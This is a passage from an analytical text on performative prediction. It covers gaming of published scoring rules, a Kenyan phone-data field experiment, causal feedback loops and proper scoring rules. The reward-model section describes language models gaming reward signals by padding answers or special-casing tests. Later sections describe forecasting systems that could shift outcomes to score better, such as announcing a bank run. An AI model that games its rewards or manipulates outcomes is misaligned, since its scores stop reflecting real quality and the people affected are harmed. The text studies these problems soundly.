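The best prediction from Z changes in every case, even when nobody games anything. After gaming, the old predictor (2/3)Z overestimates the outcome. After improvement, it underestimates the outcome, because the factor of 2/3 shrinks a real gain as if part of it were noise. An analyst who sees only that Z has gone up cannot tell whether to adjust (2/3)Z up or down.

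The first column stays fixed here because everyone responds by the same amount. If instead the institution accepts everyone above a cut-off in Z, only people just below the cut-off have a reason to raise X. Z contains information about U_Y, the unrecorded part of the outcome, so the people who raise X are no longer typical in U_Y. The relation between X and Y therefore changes as well, and in general covariate shift no longer holds. Horowitz and Rosenfeld find the same for classifiers that use both kinds of feature.

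Their own method estimates how outcomes will move and accounts for this when training the classifier. They tested it on two public datasets, with simulated responses and an outcome function they had specified themselves. On card fraud, it was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a method that anticipated changes in the features but treated outcomes as fixed, and 66.7% for ordinary training. The gain came largely from leading people to change their features in ways that made their outcomes favourable and easy to predict. However, the average welfare of the people classified, meaning the value of their decisions minus what they gave up to change, was −0.65, compared with +0.25 under ordinary training. There were more favourable outcomes, but people were worse off on average because they gave up more to change than they gained.

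Horowitz and Rosenfeld built into the spam data a causal feature that improves the outcome up to a point and then worsens it. The method that treated outcomes as fixed pushed people past that point, turning a good outcome into a bad one in 7.2% of all cases. Its estimated accuracy was about 7 percentage points too high.

### A field experiment with phone data

All of this depends on what it costs people to change their features, and most studies assume a cost function. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) measured the costs in a field experiment in Kenya, then tested whether knowing them improved predictions. A revised version, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), gives fuller results.

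The setting imitates digital credit, in which lenders score applicants by how they use their phones. People game such systems. Björkegren and colleagues cite a press report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's rules and took $30,000 in a day.

If everyone responded to a rule by the same amount, the institution could simply subtract that amount. The difficulty is that people differ. Suppose that in the chain the institution publishes the prediction α + bZ, and that a person for whom gaming is easier by a factor γ raises Z by bγ. Let γ have variance 1 and be unrelated to everything else. The institution can use α to correct for the average rise, but the differences between people remain as extra noise, and the mean squared error becomes

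2(1 − b)² + b² + b⁴

At the old weight of b = 2/3, the error is 0.86, compared with 0.67 when nobody games. The best weight is now about 0.55, which lowers the error to 0.80. A smaller weight helps because it makes the predictor less sensitive to noise in Z and gives people less reason to add noise. Björkegren and colleagues apply this idea to many features at once, allowing for how hard each one is to change. They add that a behaviour may deserve more weight if the people who find it easiest to change also tend to have high outcomes, because the change itself is then informative.

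They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners who could travel to a research centre in Nairobi. Each installed an app that recorded over 1,000 indicators of phone use. Financial regulations ruled out real loans, so the app paid people according to a characteristic it predicted, such as income or intelligence. Average weekly payouts were close to the size of a typical digital loan, about $4.80.

In the first stage, the researchers offered people a random payment for one behaviour in some weeks, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, and no such payment in others. They used the responses to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. They estimated that a reward of one cent per action would add about 29 outgoing texts a week, but only about two outgoing calls and one incoming call. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their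 behaviour as someone at the 10th.

In the second stage, people received messages offering, for example, up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were high earners. The researchers randomised which of two linear rules made the guess and whether people saw the formula. One rule came from LASSO, a standard regression method that keeps only a few features. The other was a "strategy-robust" rule, which they fitted to the behaviour they expected once the rule was in use. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) gives an example in which a participant would learn that the payment was 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 evening texts, plus 5 for every 10 calls made.

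The LASSO rule for income deducted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text and added 0.065 cents for each incoming text and 0.625 cents for each outgoing call. The robust rule cut the deduction for outgoing texts to 0.107 cents, replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which are harder to manipulate, and lowered the weight on calls only slightly, to 0.542 cents.

Over all the predicted characteristics together, the typical gap (root mean squared error) between what the app paid and what it should have paid was as follows:

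| | LASSO rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The robust rule's error was 11% lower when the formula was shown (p = 0.021). When the formula was hidden, the difference was small and not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.089). Publishing the LASSO formula raised the error by 23%, but an institution that switched to the robust rule when it published its formula would see a rise of only 9.3%.

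This is good evidence that real people game published rules and that measuring what gaming costs them limits the damage, but the evidence on the details is weaker. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.495). When people saw the formula, about three quarters of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the rewarded direction, but only 17% of all the estimates were both in that direction and statistically significant. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income to begin with. The cost model forecast an error of $7.78 for the published LASSO rules, but the actual error was $4.64. Its forecast for the robust rules was close.

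The experiment also shows when an institution can predict well without knowing the causal structure. Björkegren and colleagues did not need to know whether making calls is an effect of income or shares a common cause with it. They had already recorded the characteristics they were predicting, so any change in behavior in response to the prediction rule could only be gaming. They needed only to know how hard each behavior was to manipulate. Dropping the features that are easy to manipulate did worse in some of their simulations, because those features still contained useful information. An institution that wants people to improve, or that advises rejected applicants on what to change, also needs to know which features affect the outcome.

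### Reward models

The agent in these models need not be a person. Developers of language models commonly train a reward model on pairs of answers that people have compared, so that it gives higher scores to the kind of answer people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. The quantity they maximise is

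average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

where β sets the size of the penalty. This has the same form as a person's best response, a score minus a cost of change. The training procedure finds the response, so the language model can end up gaming the score without any intention to deceive.

Suppose the outcome Y is the quality of an answer, and the reward model has learned that better answers tend to be longer. Length is then a sign of quality, but "effect" describes it poorly, because correcting a wrong figure improves an answer without changing its length. More plausibly, thoroughness makes an answer both better and longer, so length and quality share a common cause. A confident tone is similar, at least in human writing, where knowing the subject tends to produce both confidence and correct answers. "Effect" fits signs that arise because the answer was good. For example,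 a program passes its tests because it runs correctly, and a user stops asking about a problem because the advice solved it.

Training can raise either kind of sign without raising quality, by padding answers or by special-casing the tests. The two kinds respond differently when quality improves for another reason, such as the language model making fewer factual errors. More users will then solve their problems, but the answers won't get longer, so a reward model that relied on length would miss the improvement.

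As in Example 3.1, it matters how difficult it is to change the sign compared with the outcome. Rewarding length could make answers more thorough, since thorough answers are longer. But padding is more likely, because a language model can usually add words with a much smaller change to its behaviour than it needs to reason better. Subtracting a penalty for length removes the incentive to pad, but it also penalises answers that are long because they are thorough, and it doesn't prevent the model from gaming other signs that are easy to fake.

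Whether a longer answer counts as gaming depends on what the outcome is. The reward model learns from people's judgements, and some people may prefer a longer answer simply because it looks more careful. Length then causes their approval but doesn't cause quality. Padding the answer therefore improves the outcome if that outcome is approval, but is gaming if it is quality.

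## Causal cycles: when a prediction made from an effect changes the outcome

Gaming changes the effect feature but not the outcome. An institution, however, can change the outcome by acting on a prediction. For example, when a lender charges a risky borrower more interest, it can affect whether the borrower repays. If the lender's model predicts from an effect of that outcome, the next measurement of the effect depends partly on the last prediction.

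### From a one-way graph to a cycle

The causal graph that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use for outcome performativity has three arrows. The features X influence the outcome directly (X → Y) and also through the prediction (X → Ŷ → Y). No arrow leads into X, so the graph has no cycle. An analyst can therefore hold a person's features at x, set the prediction to ŷ and ask what the average outcome would be. That average, E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)], is the same whichever model produced the prediction.

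The graph assumes that every feature is a cause of the outcome. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues consider this desirable, because using causal features discourages gaming and their relation to the outcome tends to hold in new settings. But models in practice often include non-causal features, a case that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues left for future work. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), a more recent paper on detecting outcome performativity, keeps the one-way structure from features to outcome.

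Suppose the model also uses Z, an effect of the outcome. This adds the arrows Y → Z and Z → Ŷ. Together with Ŷ → Y, they form the causal cycle Y → Z → Ŷ → Y.

### The outcome loop

No published paper is the source of the algebra below, which only adds an arrow from the prediction to the outcome in the chain X → Y → Z:

Y = X + αŶ + U_Y

Z = Y + U_Z

Ŷ = aX + bZ

For example, let Y be a borrower's financial strain, X the loss of income that contributes to it, and Z a record of late payments. The lender uses Ŷ, its estimate of the strain, to set the interest rate. The number α is the extra strain that results from each unit of predicted strain.

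Substituting the second and third equations into the first gives

Y = X + α[aX + b(Y + U_Z)] + U_Y

and collecting the terms in Y gives

Y = [(1 + αa)X + U_Y + αbU_Z] / (1 − αb)

The product αb is the loop gain, the factor by which one trip around the cycle multiplies a disturbance. An extra unit of strain raises the late-payment record by 1, which raises the prediction by b, which raises the strain by αb.

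With a = b = 0.5, the lender uses (X + Z)/2, the best predictor when nobody acts on it. If α = 0.8, the loop gain is 0.4 and

Y = 2.33X + 1.67U_Y + 0.67U_Z

Without the lender's response, the outcome would be X + U_Y. The response magnifies both influences and adds a third, U_Z, which is measurement error, such as a clerk recording an on-time payment as late. This error would otherwise affect only the record, but the lender's response makes it a cause of the borrower's strain.

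If b = 0, the term in U_Z disappears, and an error in the record of late payments cannot affect the outcome. But a cause feature can also be recorded with error. If the lender overstates the loss of income by V, the prediction rises by aV and the strain by αaV. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues mention a similar case, where a college predicts students' performance from an SAT score that measures their ability with some error. The error can affect how students do, through the prediction and the decisions that follow it. But the college does not test its students again, so the error enters the prediction only once. In the lending example, when b is above 0, the loop increases the error's effect on strain from αaV to αaV/(1 − αb).

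### A false reading, step by step

Suppose a borrower is under no unusual strain (X = U_Y = 0), but a clerical error raises their late-payment record by 1. The lender reviews the loan every month, and the error stays on file.

| Review | Record, Z | Prediction, Ŷ | Strain that follows, Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Second | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Third | 1.56 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Eventually | 1.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

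The first prediction raises the interest rate, which causes a strain of 0.4. The borrower then pays late, so the second record contains a real 0.4 on top of the false 1. Each later increase in strain is 0.4 times the one before, and the total strain approaches 0.4/(1 − 0.4) = 0.67.

In the lender's records, the false reading looks increasingly justified. If nobody acted on the prediction, it would be 0.5 and the true strain 0, a gap of 0.5. In the loop, the gap shrinks to 0.17 because the strain has risen towards the prediction. At α = 1, the clerical error would cause as much strain as was predicted, and the gap would vanish.

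Correcting the record removes the harm only gradually. If a clerk removes the error after the first review, the strain of 0.4 still shows up in the second record. The strain then falls to 0.16, then 0.06, and continues toward zero.

The loop also makes gaming harder to distinguish from improvement. The intervention do(Z := 3) left the expected outcome at 0 in the original chain, but in the loop it sets the expected prediction to 1.5 and the expected outcome to 1.2. A borrower who hides late payments therefore gets a lower interest rate and ends up under less strain. This counts as improvement under Miller and colleagues' definition, although the borrower has only falsified a record.

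### When the response damps the outcome

If the response pushes the outcome in the opposite direction to the prediction, α is below 0. Let Y be a patient's blood pressure relative to a healthy level and Z the reading from a cuff. A doctor estimates the pressure and prescribes a drug in proportion, which lowers the pressure by 0.8 for each unit of the estimate. With α = −0.8 and the same weights, the loop gain is −0.4 and

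Y = 0.43X + 0.71U_Y − 0.29U_Z

The loop now shrinks the original influences. A cuff that reads 1 too high leads the doctor to treat a healthy patient, whose pressure falls by 0.4. The lower reading leads to a smaller dose, so the pressure rises to −0.24, then falls to −0.30 and settles at −0.29. The final gap between the estimate and the true pressure is 0.64, compared with 0.5 without treatment. Measurement error is therefore easier to detect in a damping loop and harder to detect in an amplifying one.

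The sign of α determines whether a model that uses effects makes the outcome more or less variable. The table compares two predictors, (X + Z)/2 and Ŷ = X, which are the best with Z and without it, respectively, when nobody acts on the predictions.

| α | Outcome when the model uses X and Z | Its variance | Variance when the model uses X alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | X + U_Y | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.33X + 1.67U_Y + 0.67U_Z | 8.67 | 4.24 |
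| −0.8 | 0.43X + 0.71U_Y − 0.29U_Z | 0.78 | 1.04 |

Using the effect as a feature roughly doubles the variance when predictions make the outcome worse, but reduces the variance when they lead to treatment. Only the cuff reading reflects U_Y, the unrecorded causes of high blood pressure, so a doctor who looks only at risk factors cannot adjust the dose for them. A thermostat likewise measures the temperature of the room instead of predicting it from the weather and the insulation. So a causal cycle is not in itself a reason to drop an effect feature. Even in a damping loop, though, using the feature has a drawback, because a faulty cuff leads to the wrong dose.

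### The measurement loop

A prediction can also alter the effect feature without altering the outcome. Suppose that a doctor who has been warned about a patient looks harder for symptoms and records more of them, while the illness stays the same. The equations, again derived for this chain and not drawn from a paper, are

Y = X + U_Y

Z = Y + βŶ + U_Z

Ŷ = aX + bZ

where β is the change in the recorded symptoms for each unit of the prediction. Substituting for Z gives

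Ŷ = [aX + b(Y + U_Z)] / (1 − βb)

The cycle is now Z → Ŷ → Z, with a loop gain of βb. The outcome influences this cycle without being influenced by it. With β = 0.8 and a = b = 0.5, a false reading of 1 for a healthy patient produces successive predictions of 0.5, 0.7, 0.78 and eventually 0.83, while the illness stays at 0.

These are the same predictions as for the borrower in the outcome loop. In the outcome loop, Z = X + αŶ + U_Y + U_Z, and in the measurement loop, Z = X + βŶ + U_Y + U_Z. If α equals β, then X, Z and Ŷ have the same joint distribution in both loops. An analyst who records only the features and the predictions cannot tell which loop is operating, however much data they collect.

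The model needs a different correction in each loop. For a person with X = 1 and no noise, both loops lead to a prediction of 1.67. In the outcome loop the outcome is 2.33, so the prediction is too low. In the measurement loop the outcome is 1, so the prediction is too high. With these numbers the mean squared error is 1.17 in both loops, so the analyst can't use it to tell which correction to make. The analyst needs measurements of the outcome that do not come through Z.

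Negative values raise the same problem. A patient who learns of a high predicted risk of infection may take an antibiotic that treats the infection, or a fever-reducing drug that only lowers the temperature. If both drugs lower the temperature by the same amount, the later readings and predictions are the same, but the patient is recovering only if they took the antibiotic.

Both loops can operate at once. If the prediction changes the outcome by αŶ and adds a further βŶ to the reading, the loop gain is (α + β)b. With α = β = 1.2 and b = 0.5, each loop on its own has a gain of 0.6, but together they have a gain of 1.2.

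### Causes come before their effects

One objection to all this is that nothing can cause itself. A late payment in March cannot raise the interest rate that made the borrower pay late in March, so a graph with a cycle must be a mistake. Hardt and Recht's time-indexed version of investment and growth suggests the fix, which is to give each variable a date:

Y₁ → Z₁ → Ŷ₁ → Y₂ → Z₂ → Ŷ₂ → Y₃ → …

This graph has no cycle. Today's outcome affects today's reading, which affects tomorrow's outcome through the prediction. Raising Z₁ by 1 raises Y₂ by αb.

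The objection is right about the graph, but the feedback remains. If X, U_Y and U_Z stay the same over time, the dated equations reduce to

Yₜ₊₁ = αbYₜ + (1 + αa)X + U_Y + αbU_Z

Each step multiplies the distance from the final value by αb, so if |αb| is below 1, the outcome settles at the value that the cyclic equations give. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) describes cyclic models as approximations of a process that is acyclic over time, or as descriptions of only its equilibrium. One of its examples is a market, in which the price depends on the quantities people supply and demand, and those quantities depend on the price.

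The loop gain determines how soon the equilibrium becomes a fair description. With a gain of 0.4 and monthly reviews, the borrower's strain is within about 1% of its final value after five months. With a gain of 0.9 this takes 44 months, and the borrower's income or the lender's model will probably have changed by then. The assumption of Perdomo and colleagues that a model always produces the same distribution of data therefore holds only once the outcomes have settled.

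The results also depend on the assumption that the noise lasts. A permanent clerical error or a badly calibrated cuff fits this assumption, but ordinary variation between readings does not. If U_Y and U_Z take new values every month, each individual's outcome keeps changing, although the spread of outcomes across the population still settles when |αb| is below 1. With a gain of 0.4, fresh reading errors add 0.19 to the variance of the outcome, compared with 0.44 for lasting errors.

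In some cases, the influence does not go around the cycle a second time, as when a school predicts graduation from earlier test scores. The scores share causes with graduation, such as the pupil's ability, but are not effects of it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) allows for such features in an extension of its model, where the forecast may depend on covariates that share hidden causes with the outcome. An error in a test score can still affect the pupil by leading the school to offer or withhold help, but the effect does not build up. The cyclic equations apply when people measure an outcome, act on the measurement and then measure the outcome again.

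### When cyclic equations have a solution

In an acyclic model, we can always compute every variable from the noise by starting with those that have no parents and following the arrows. In a cyclic model, each variable in a cycle depends on another, so we have to solve their equations together. Bongers and colleagues define a solution as a set of random variables that satisfies all the equations at once, and they show by example that there may be many solutions or none. Any random variable solves X₁ = X₂ and X₂ = X₁ if we use it for both X₁ and X₂, but X₁ = X₂ + 1 and X₂ = X₁ have no solution because together they imply X₁ = X₁ + 1.

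A model is uniquely solvable if its equations have exactly one solution for almost every value of the noise. It then has a single well-defined distribution. A linear model is uniquely solvable if and only if a certain matrix is invertible. In the outcome loop, the determinant of this matrix is 1 − αb, so the equations have exactly one solution unless the loop gain is 1. At a gain of 1, the terms in Y cancel and leave (1 + αa)X + U_Y + U_Z = 0, which is false for almost everyone.

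The outcome may never reach the equations' solution, even when that solution is unique. Suppose α is 2.4 and b is 0.5, so the gain is 1.2. For a false reading of 1, the formula gives a strain of 1.2/(1 − 1.2) = −6, as if the clerical error made the borrower much better off. But month by month, the strain goes 1.2, 2.64, 4.37 and keeps growing. It would stay at −6 only if it started there. The equations have a unique solution whenever αb ≠ 1, but the strain settles to it from other starting values only if |αb| < 1. In practice, something such as a legal cap on interest or a default eventually stops the growth, and the linear equations no longer apply.

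Interventions can also change whether a solution exists. Setting a variable cuts the loops that pass through it, which usually helps, but it can also remove a solution. For example, a clinic might have both kinds of feedback, with α = −1 because treatment works, β = 2 because doctors look harder for symptoms in patients with high scores, and b = 0.5. The combined gain is (−1 + 2) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the predictions settle. If an outside intervention then holds the illness at a fixed level, treatment no longer affects it, and only the measurement loop remains, with a gain of 2 × 0.5 = 1. The recorded symptoms rise by the same amount at every visit, and the equations have no solution, because treatment no longer offsets the extra symptoms that doctors find.

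Bongers and colleagues define a class of "simple" models in which this cannot happen. A model is simple if every subset of its equations has a unique solution for the variables on their left-hand sides, given the values of all the others. Simple models have unique distributions before and after any intervention that sets variables to fixed values, and their arrows keep their ordinary causal meaning. The outcome loop is simple unless αb = 1, but the clinic's model is not simple.

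### Reading independence from a cyclic graph

In an acyclic graph, two variables must be independent if every path between them is blocked, a rule called d-separation. Holding a variable on a path fixed blocks the path, unless the variable is a common effect of its two neighbours on the path. A common effect blocks the path until we fix it or something downstream of it. In the chain X → Y → Z, fixing Y blocks the only path between X and Z, so people with the same Y have the same distribution of Z, whatever their X.

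The outcome loop destroys this independence. With normally distributed noise, α = 0.8 and a = b = 0.5, the average reading among people with given values of X and Y is

1.21Y − 0.48X

A borrower under heavy strain despite a small loss of income has probably had a false late payment on file, because such errors now cause strain. Here d-separation still gives the right answer. Z now influences Y through the prediction, so Y is a common effect of X and Z, and conditioning on Y opens a path between them.

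The loop changes P(Z|Y), even though the lender records late payments exactly as before. The average reading for a given Y was Y in the original chain and is 1.08Y in the loop. It changes again whenever the lender changes how strongly its rates depend on the prediction. The Bayes' rule correction for label shift relies on a fixed P(Z|Y), so it gives wrong answers in the loop. The equation Z = Y + U_Z still holds, but U_Z is no longer independent of Y.

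In other cyclic models d-separation itself fails. Bongers and colleagues give an example with four variables, in which X₁ and X₂ are independent noise and

X₃ = X₁X₄ + E₃

X₄ = X₂X₃ + E₄

This has the form of an outcome loop in which the strengths vary from case to case. X₃ plays the part of the outcome and X₄ the prediction, X₁ is how strongly the outcome responds to the prediction, and X₂ is how strongly the prediction responds to the outcome. Every path from X₁ to X₂ runs through X₃ and X₄, and according to d-separation, fixing both makes X₁ and X₂ independent. In fact they are dependent. In the *Supplement to “Foundations of Structural Causal Models”*, Bongers and colleagues solve the two equations and obtain

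X₃ = (X₁E₄ + E₃) / (1 − X₁X₂)

with the same denominator for X₄. The denominator is 1 minus the loop gain, and it ties X₁ and X₂ together. The joint density of the four variables contains the factor |1 − X₁X₂|, which we cannot split into one part for X₁ and another for X₂.

For linear models, Bongers and colleagues report that d-separation remains valid if the model is uniquely solvable, the noise has a density and every equation contains some noise. The equation Ŷ = aX + bZ has no noise term, because the prediction is an exact function of the features. If we substitute it into the equation for Y, two equations remain, each with its own noise, and the outcome loop meets the noise condition.

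The general replacement for d-separation is σ-separation, a stricter rule that Forré and Mooij developed in earlier work. Under this rule, fixing a variable that is not a common effect on a path blocks the path only if the variable has an arrow along it to a variable outside its own cycle. In the outcome loop, fixing Y no longer blocks X → Y → Z, because Y and Z lie on the same cycle. But if the lender sends a copy of the record to a credit bureau that plays no part in setting the rate, fixing Z does block the path from Y to the copy. σ-separation implies fewer independences than d-separation, but those it implies hold in every simple model, linear or not. Several methods designed to infer acyclic causal graphs from data also work on simple cyclic models when σ-separation replaces d-separation.

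## When no prediction, or more than one, comes true

Because the response to the prediction is a straight line, the outcome loop has exactly one solution unless its loop gain is 1. Many institutions instead act when a prediction crosses a threshold. There may then be no prediction that would come true, or several.

### The argument of 1954

Morgenstern held that a published economic forecast invalidates itself. In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, answered that a forecaster can allow for the effect of publication. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the 1954 argument in its simplest form. Let the outcome be a number between 0 and 1, such as a vote share, and let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when the forecaster publishes ŷ. A forecast is self-consistent if R(ŷ) = ŷ. The outcome cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above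 a forecast of 1. If R is continuous, R(ŷ) − ŷ cannot go from positive to negative without being zero at some ŷ, and that forecast comes true.

Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if the published forecast showed a tie, and each point of forecast above 50% lowers the candidate's share by half a point because confident supporters stay at home. A forecast of 60% then produces a vote of 55%, but a forecast of 56.7% comes true. So a forecaster who knows how voters respond can publish a correct forecast even though raising the forecast lowers the vote. The argument proves only that such a forecast exists. It doesn't provide a method for finding one or rule out there being several.

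### Threshold decisions

Boeken and colleagues give a stylised example in which the argument fails. Policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of a wave of Covid-19 is above ½. Distancing always prevents the wave, and without it the wave always comes. A forecast above ½ is therefore followed by no wave, and a forecast of ½ or less is followed by a wave, so every forecast is wrong by at least ½.

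If R jumps only upwards, at least one forecast still comes true. On a graph of outcome against forecast, R starts on or above the diagonal line where the two are equal and ends on or below it. A downward jump can take R from above the diagonal to below it without touching it, but an upward jump cannot. Downward jumps are typical when a bad forecast triggers help, and upward jumps when it triggers something that makes the outcome worse, such as a panic.

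Schools use thresholds of the first kind. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) notes that counsellors often give extra attention to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a fixed cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.6 and help adds 0.2 to a pupil's chance. For a pupil whose chance without help is 0.55, any prediction below 0.6 leads to a chance of 0.75 and any other prediction leads to 0.55, so no prediction is correct. For a pupil who starts at 0.3, a prediction of 0.5 leads to help and comes true. The problem affects only pupils whom help would move across the cut-off. It would disappear if the school reduced its help gradually as the prediction rose, because R would then be continuous.

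### When the signal already reflects the decision

An institution may take its prediction from a market price instead of a model. The price of a bank's shares is an effect of the bank's condition, so a low price suggests trouble. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2010) studies company directors, activist shareholders and bank supervisors who use prices this way to decide whether to step in. Traders anticipate the decision and the price adjusts to it, so the price may reveal less about the original problem.

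In a made-up example, a board rescues any bank worth less than 50, and a rescue adds 10 to the bank's value. Traders know what each bank is worth and expect the board to decide correctly.

| Value without a rescue | Rescue? | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | yes | 45 |
| 45 | yes | 55 |
| 55 | no | 55 |
| 65 | no | 65 |

A price of 55, like any price from 50 up to 60, can belong to either a failing bank that traders expect the board to rescue or a healthy bank that needs no rescue. Prices outside that range still identify the bank's value, but they belong to banks far from the cut-off, which are the easiest to judge by other means.

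A rule based on the price alone does not help. If the board rescues every bank with a price below 50, the bank worth 45 without a rescue has no correct price. At a price of 45, the board rescues it and it is worth 55. At a price of 55, the board does not rescue it and it is worth 45. Raising the cut-off to 60 moves the problem to the bank worth 55 without a rescue. This is the same downward jump as before, with the price as the forecast.

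The board can work out a bank's exact value from an ambiguous price if it combines the price with a rough inspection of its own. Two banks with the same price differ in value by 10, so an inspection that is never off by as much as 5 is enough to distinguish them. If the inspection suggests a value of 48 and the price is 55, the bank must be worth 45. In an earlier version of the paper, Goldstein, Bond and Prescott show that supervision by market prices is feasible only when the gap between the market's information and the regulator's is not too large. A supervisor who stops inspecting banks because investors already watch them therefore makes market prices less useful.

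Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford studied a similar problem in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (1997), where a central bank sets policy using private forecasts of inflation. They prove that if the bank aims to keep the private forecast exactly on target, there is typically no rational-expectations equilibrium, meaning no state in which the forecasts are correct given the policy they lead to. This holds even when the forecasters are careful and well informed.

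A much simpler model than Bernanke and Woodford's shows why. It measures inflation and the forecast f as deviations from the target. Forecasters see a shock s that the bank does not, and the bank raises interest rates in proportion to f, so that inflation is s − φf, where φ is the strength of the bank's response. The forecast comes true only if f = s/(1 + φ). With φ = 1, half the shock remains in inflation, and with φ = 9, a tenth remains. No finite φ removes it all. If the forecast were always on target, it would be the same whatever the shock, and the bank could not learn from it which interest rate would keep inflation on target. A large φ also magnifies the bank's errors in reading the forecast, so that with φ = 9 an error of 0.1 moves inflation by 0.9. Bernanke and Woodford also show that looser rules based on forecasts are prone to the opposite failure, many equilibria.

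### Several predictions that come true

Suppose an event has probability 0.1 when the forecast is below 0.5 and 0.7 otherwise. The probability jumps upwards at 0.5, and the forecasts 0.1 and 0.7 both come true. The expected squared error of a forecast p that comes true is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the lower forecast and 0.21 for the higher one.

An analyst can refit the forecast repeatedly by measuring how often the event happens under the current forecast and publishing that frequency as the next forecast. If the starting forecast is below 0.5, the forecast moves to 0.1 after one round and stays there. If it is 0.5 or above, refitting leads to 0.7. Both 0.1 and 0.7 are performatively stable.

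A forecaster who knows how the outcome responds to the prediction and wants the lowest squared error will choose 0.1, whatever the starting point. This choice also benefits borrowers if the event is a loan default, but if the event is a pupil's graduation, it means that 90% of pupils do not graduate.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a smooth example with three self-consistent forecasts. A newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast p of the probability of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual probability is then

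R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all come true, but refitting settles only on 0.1 and 0.9. A forecast of 0.55 produces a probability of 0.54, and a forecast of 0.65 produces 0.66, so refitting moves both away from 0.6. The slope of R, which corresponds to the loop gain here, is 0.4 at 0.1, 1.225 at 0.6 and 0.64 at 0.9.

The forecast of 0.6 also has the highest expected squared error of the three, at 0.24, against 0.09 for each of the others. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any event that either happens or does not, a self-consistent forecast that lies between two others never scores best. If we judge forecasts only by whether they come true and how low their expected error is, forecasting a 10% chance of a bank run is as good as forecasting a 90% chance.

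### Why proper scoring rules can reward incorrect forecasts

A scoring rule scores a forecast based on the outcome. It is proper if a forecaster who believes that an event has probability q maximizes their expected score by reporting q, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. Negative squared error is strictly proper, and so is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, which is the standard training objective for language models. These guarantees assume that q does not depend on what the forecaster reports.

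When the forecast influences the event, the expected squared error of a forecast p is

(p − R(p))² + R(p)(1 − R(p))

The first term measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second how hard the event is to predict. At a self-consistent forecast the first term is zero, and a small departure adds only the square of a small number to it. But the same departure changes the second term in direct proportion. It therefore pays to shade the forecast in whichever direction makes the event more predictable, unless R is flat at that point or the chance is exactly ½. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best forecast, if it lies strictly between 0 and 1, satisfies

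p − R(p) = R′(p)(p − ½)

In the biased-coin example, R has slope 0.2 at X = +1 and the optimal forecast is 0.83. The formula gives an error of 0.07, which is the gap between that forecast and the actual chance of 0.77.

The effect is more troubling in the bank-run example. With the function above, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 1, rather than 0.1 or 0.9. If the newspaper announces that a run is certain, the probability of a run becomes 94.6% and the expected error is 0.054. The best low forecast is about 0.03, with an expected error of 0.078. A system that minimised expected squared error and accounted for how readers react would therefore announce a run.

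Changing the scoring rule does not solve the problem in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule there is some response under which the only self-consistent forecast does not score best, even though the response damps the forecast's influence. They also show that if the response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being self-consistent.

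For events with two possible outcomes, some proper scoring rules make the error as small as we like, provided the slope of the response has a known limit. But these rules penalize misreports very unevenly. With a slope of at most 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.01, a small misreport near a probability of ⅔ lowers the forecaster's score about 360 times as much as the same misreport near ½. A model trained on such a score might learn almost nothing about probabilities near ½. With three outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and for weak responses the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the strength of the response.

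To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random linear responses with five possible outcomes and squared-error scoring. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it produced was 0.10. The errors can therefore be more than negligible, but the responses are artificial, so this figure is not an estimate of the errors' size in practice. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) reaches the same negative conclusion in a narrower model and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive in that model.

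Another remedy is to change how the forecaster optimises. If the forecaster treats the probabilities as fixed while choosing a report, and updates them only afterwards, it can settle only on a self-consistent forecast. Repeated refitting works this way. So does ordinary gradient training on observed outcomes, which adjusts the forecast to score better on the outcome that occurred, ignoring how a different forecast would have changed that outcome. Neither method picks a forecast because it makes the event easier to predict. A method that tries out whole forecasts and keeps those with better results brings back the incentive to do so, because the results reflect each forecast's influence on the outcome.

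### When training gives a model a reason to shift its data

The choice of training method can therefore determine whether a model learns to change what it predicts. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this with small simulated problems in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. In one, a model predicts two random numbers, both with mean 0, so the correct prediction is 0 for both. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no variance at the next step. The false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step and makes the first number easier to predict at the next.

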